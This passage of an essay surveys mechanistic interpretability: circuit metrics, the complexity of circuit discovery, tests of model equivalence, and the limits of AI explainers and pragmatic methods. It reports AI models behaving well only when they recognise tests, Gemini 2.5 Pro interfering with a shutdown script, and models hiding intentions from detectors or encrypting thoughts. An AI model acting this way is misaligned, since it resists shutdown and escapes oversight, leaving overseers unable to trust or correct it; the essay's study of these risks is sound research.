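Stricter tests only partly help. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván examined the three tests, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, that Wang and colleagues used on the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small. They show that a circuit can pass all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes them. Some incomplete circuits even become complete when a researcher removes parts.

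### Finding the smallest circuit can be intractable

Researchers could agree to prefer the smallest circuit that works, but they would still have to find it. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The search could still be easy, since many problems with a huge number of options have shortcuts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied whether a shortcut could exist for MLPs.

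Finding a small set of neurons that is enough to produce a network's output on a single input is provably NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

An example shows what goes wrong with the obvious approach. Suppose a network's output is on only if six checks all pass, and each check passes if at least one of the neurons connected to it is on:

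| Neuron | Checks it makes pass |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

A researcher who always adds the most useful neuron next will begin with A, then still need B and C for checks 5 and 6. That makes three neurons, although B and C alone are enough. The smallest set is easy to find among three neurons, but finding it among thousands becomes the set cover problem, which is itself NP-hard.

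The problem is even harder if the circuit has to work on every input. Adolfi and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions, that for many versions of the problem no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation.

These results concern the worst case, so real networks may be easier, and researchers may not need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues found that it is easy to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which only has to contain at least one part it can't do without. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and switch off more and more of them until the output breaks. The last neuron switched off was essential to whatever was left. With 1,024 neurons, halving the range each time finds such a neuron in about ten tests. The researcher can then intervene on that neuron, though the circuit around it may be much larger than necessary.

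### When two interpretations count as the same

Sun and Toneva respond to the ambiguity by treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A difference between interpretations therefore matters only if some network could implement one and not the other.

They also devised a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without saying what it is:

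1. Make variants of each model by altering parts that lie outside its circuit for the task. These changes shouldn't affect the interpretation.
2. Check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear formula can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do this for both models and repeat the whole procedure n times, counting the number of times s that the model's own variant is at least as close.

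The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons won by a model's own variant. With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If a model's own variant wins 190 of them, s/n is 1.9 and the score is 0.1, so the models are easy to tell apart. If it wins 105, the score is 0.95, and the models are almost indistinguishable from variants of each other.

Sun and Toneva tried this on the 600 transformers they had built from six programs for checking a list of ten numbers. Models built from the same program scored high. Models built from different programs that start by sorting the list scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against models built from programs that look for duplicates. The score therefore also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

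They next compared language models on the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share a different one. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters was equivalent to one with 2.8 billion.

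That last result suggests an indirect route to large models, in which researchers explain a small model and then show that a large one works the same way. But to make the variants in the first step of the test, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of the large model were outside its circuit, and they took this from earlier studies of the same models. Someone starting on a new model would have to find the circuit first, which is much of the work that the indirect route was supposed to avoid.

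Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all words and higher for closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence, where grammar matters most. Researchers may therefore be able to explain a few kinds of prediction through simpler tasks, but this is far from explaining all of them.

### Trusting the explainer

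One argument is that AI explainers shift the need for trust without reducing it. If people can't read a large model, or even the program extracted from it, they need an AI system to read it for them. That system is also a network nobody can read, so people have to trust its explanation. If they use a second AI to explain the first, they have to trust the second one.

Explainers often make false claims, as natural language autoencoders do. The best explainers also tend to be copies of the model they describe, or closely related models. If that model had learned to conceal something, a copy of it might conceal the same thing.

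The best reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether or not the source is honest. Similarly, a person can test a program from an untrusted AI by comparing its outputs with the network's.

This works when the explanation makes definite predictions and the inputs that matter are available. If the program is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that N random tests all miss the error is (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a thousand, 10,000 tests miss it about once in 22,000 attempts. When p is one in a billion, even a million tests miss it 99.9% of the time. Random testing is therefore good at catching ordinary mistakes but likely to miss a backdoor triggered by a single phrase.

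Adolfi and colleagues' results show the same limit. Checking a proposed circuit on a single input takes one run of the network, but there is no known fast way even to check it for all inputs unless the explainer also supplies a proof, which a simple program can check line by line. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with guarantees of this kind, though a proof can be far harder to produce than the explanation.

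English explanations are harder to check than programs, especially when they concern hidden motives. Asking the explainer several times doesn't help much, because it can repeat the same mistake, as Claude did with the languages of the text models.

A program can also match every output of a network while using different steps. Gao therefore wants researchers to test an explanation by replacing the model's activations with the values the explanation implies, then checking whether the model still performs well. According to Gao, every existing method scored exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers could devise in 2025. Tigges and colleagues have since done fairly well on a similar test, but for one neuron at a time.

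Where a good check exists, people have to trust the checking code and the choice of inputs instead of the explainer. Both are much shorter, and people can read them. So I think the regress is a serious problem for prose about a model's state of mind but a fairly minor one for code.

### What partial understanding is worth

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Nanda, once aimed to reverse engineer networks completely, but gave this up as a main goal in 2025. The team thinks networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It attributes nearly all the field's successes to the legible part. It is willing to ignore the tail or bound its effects, and to judge research by whether it helps with a concrete safety-related task.

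Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's usual tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well on them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more effort to develop, did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the same case to argue for testing research on concrete tasks.

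The case is a good argument for partial understanding, but it also shows a drawback. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction may have included something related to misalignment, so that changing it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but someone who knew how the model recognised tests could rule it out.

Sometimes researchers don't need even partial knowledge of a model's insides to explain its behavior. When Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

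In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda said that detecting roughly 90% of the concepts a model is using, roughly 90% of the time, should help people muddle through if they combine it with other methods. Nanda did not expect it to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*). Repeated checks will probably catch a dangerous plan eventually if the misses are random, but they will keep missing the model's most dangerous concepts if those are also the hardest to detect.

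Gao places more value on knowing why a method works. Programmers can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but when they switch to a debugger, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. This understanding should also carry over better to future models, because a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning.

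Gao thinks partial understanding is valuable mainly when it is rigorous and can be extended. The sparse circuits that Gao and colleagues found at OpenAI use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for a task about as complex as completing a sentence with "Mary", for which Wang and colleagues needed 26 whole attention heads. Gao and colleagues also used a slightly stricter test. Gao hopes to build up to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to apply the lessons from it to making an interpretable GPT-2. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible.

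One of Gao's readers added that pragmatic methods may work only up to a point. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds bad intentions, training also rewards the model for having those intentions in a form the detector misses. Another reader described the worst case, a model that encrypts its thoughts and passes every test. A deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade, but nobody has shown this, and using any explanation in training would create the same pressure to evade it.

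*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's insides but compete against simpler methods that skip it, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. It cites natural language autoencoders as a method that neither explains the model nor improves scores, and tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". That seems too harsh on these autoencoders. They led Anthropic to faulty training data that explained why a model was answering in the wrong language, which is both a useful result and a small piece of understanding.

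Views range from commercial optimism to outright scepticism. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* predicts that people can make the most advanced systems understandable, and says the open question is whether they will do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut the resources for mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

Google DeepMind's team says ambitious work should be one bet among several, and Gao doesn't object to pragmatic work. They disagree about the messy tail. If it only makes a model slightly better at predicting text, ignoring it does little harm. If it also determines what the model does in rare, high-stakes situations, then a bound on its effects is essential, and nobody yet knows how to calculate one for a large model.
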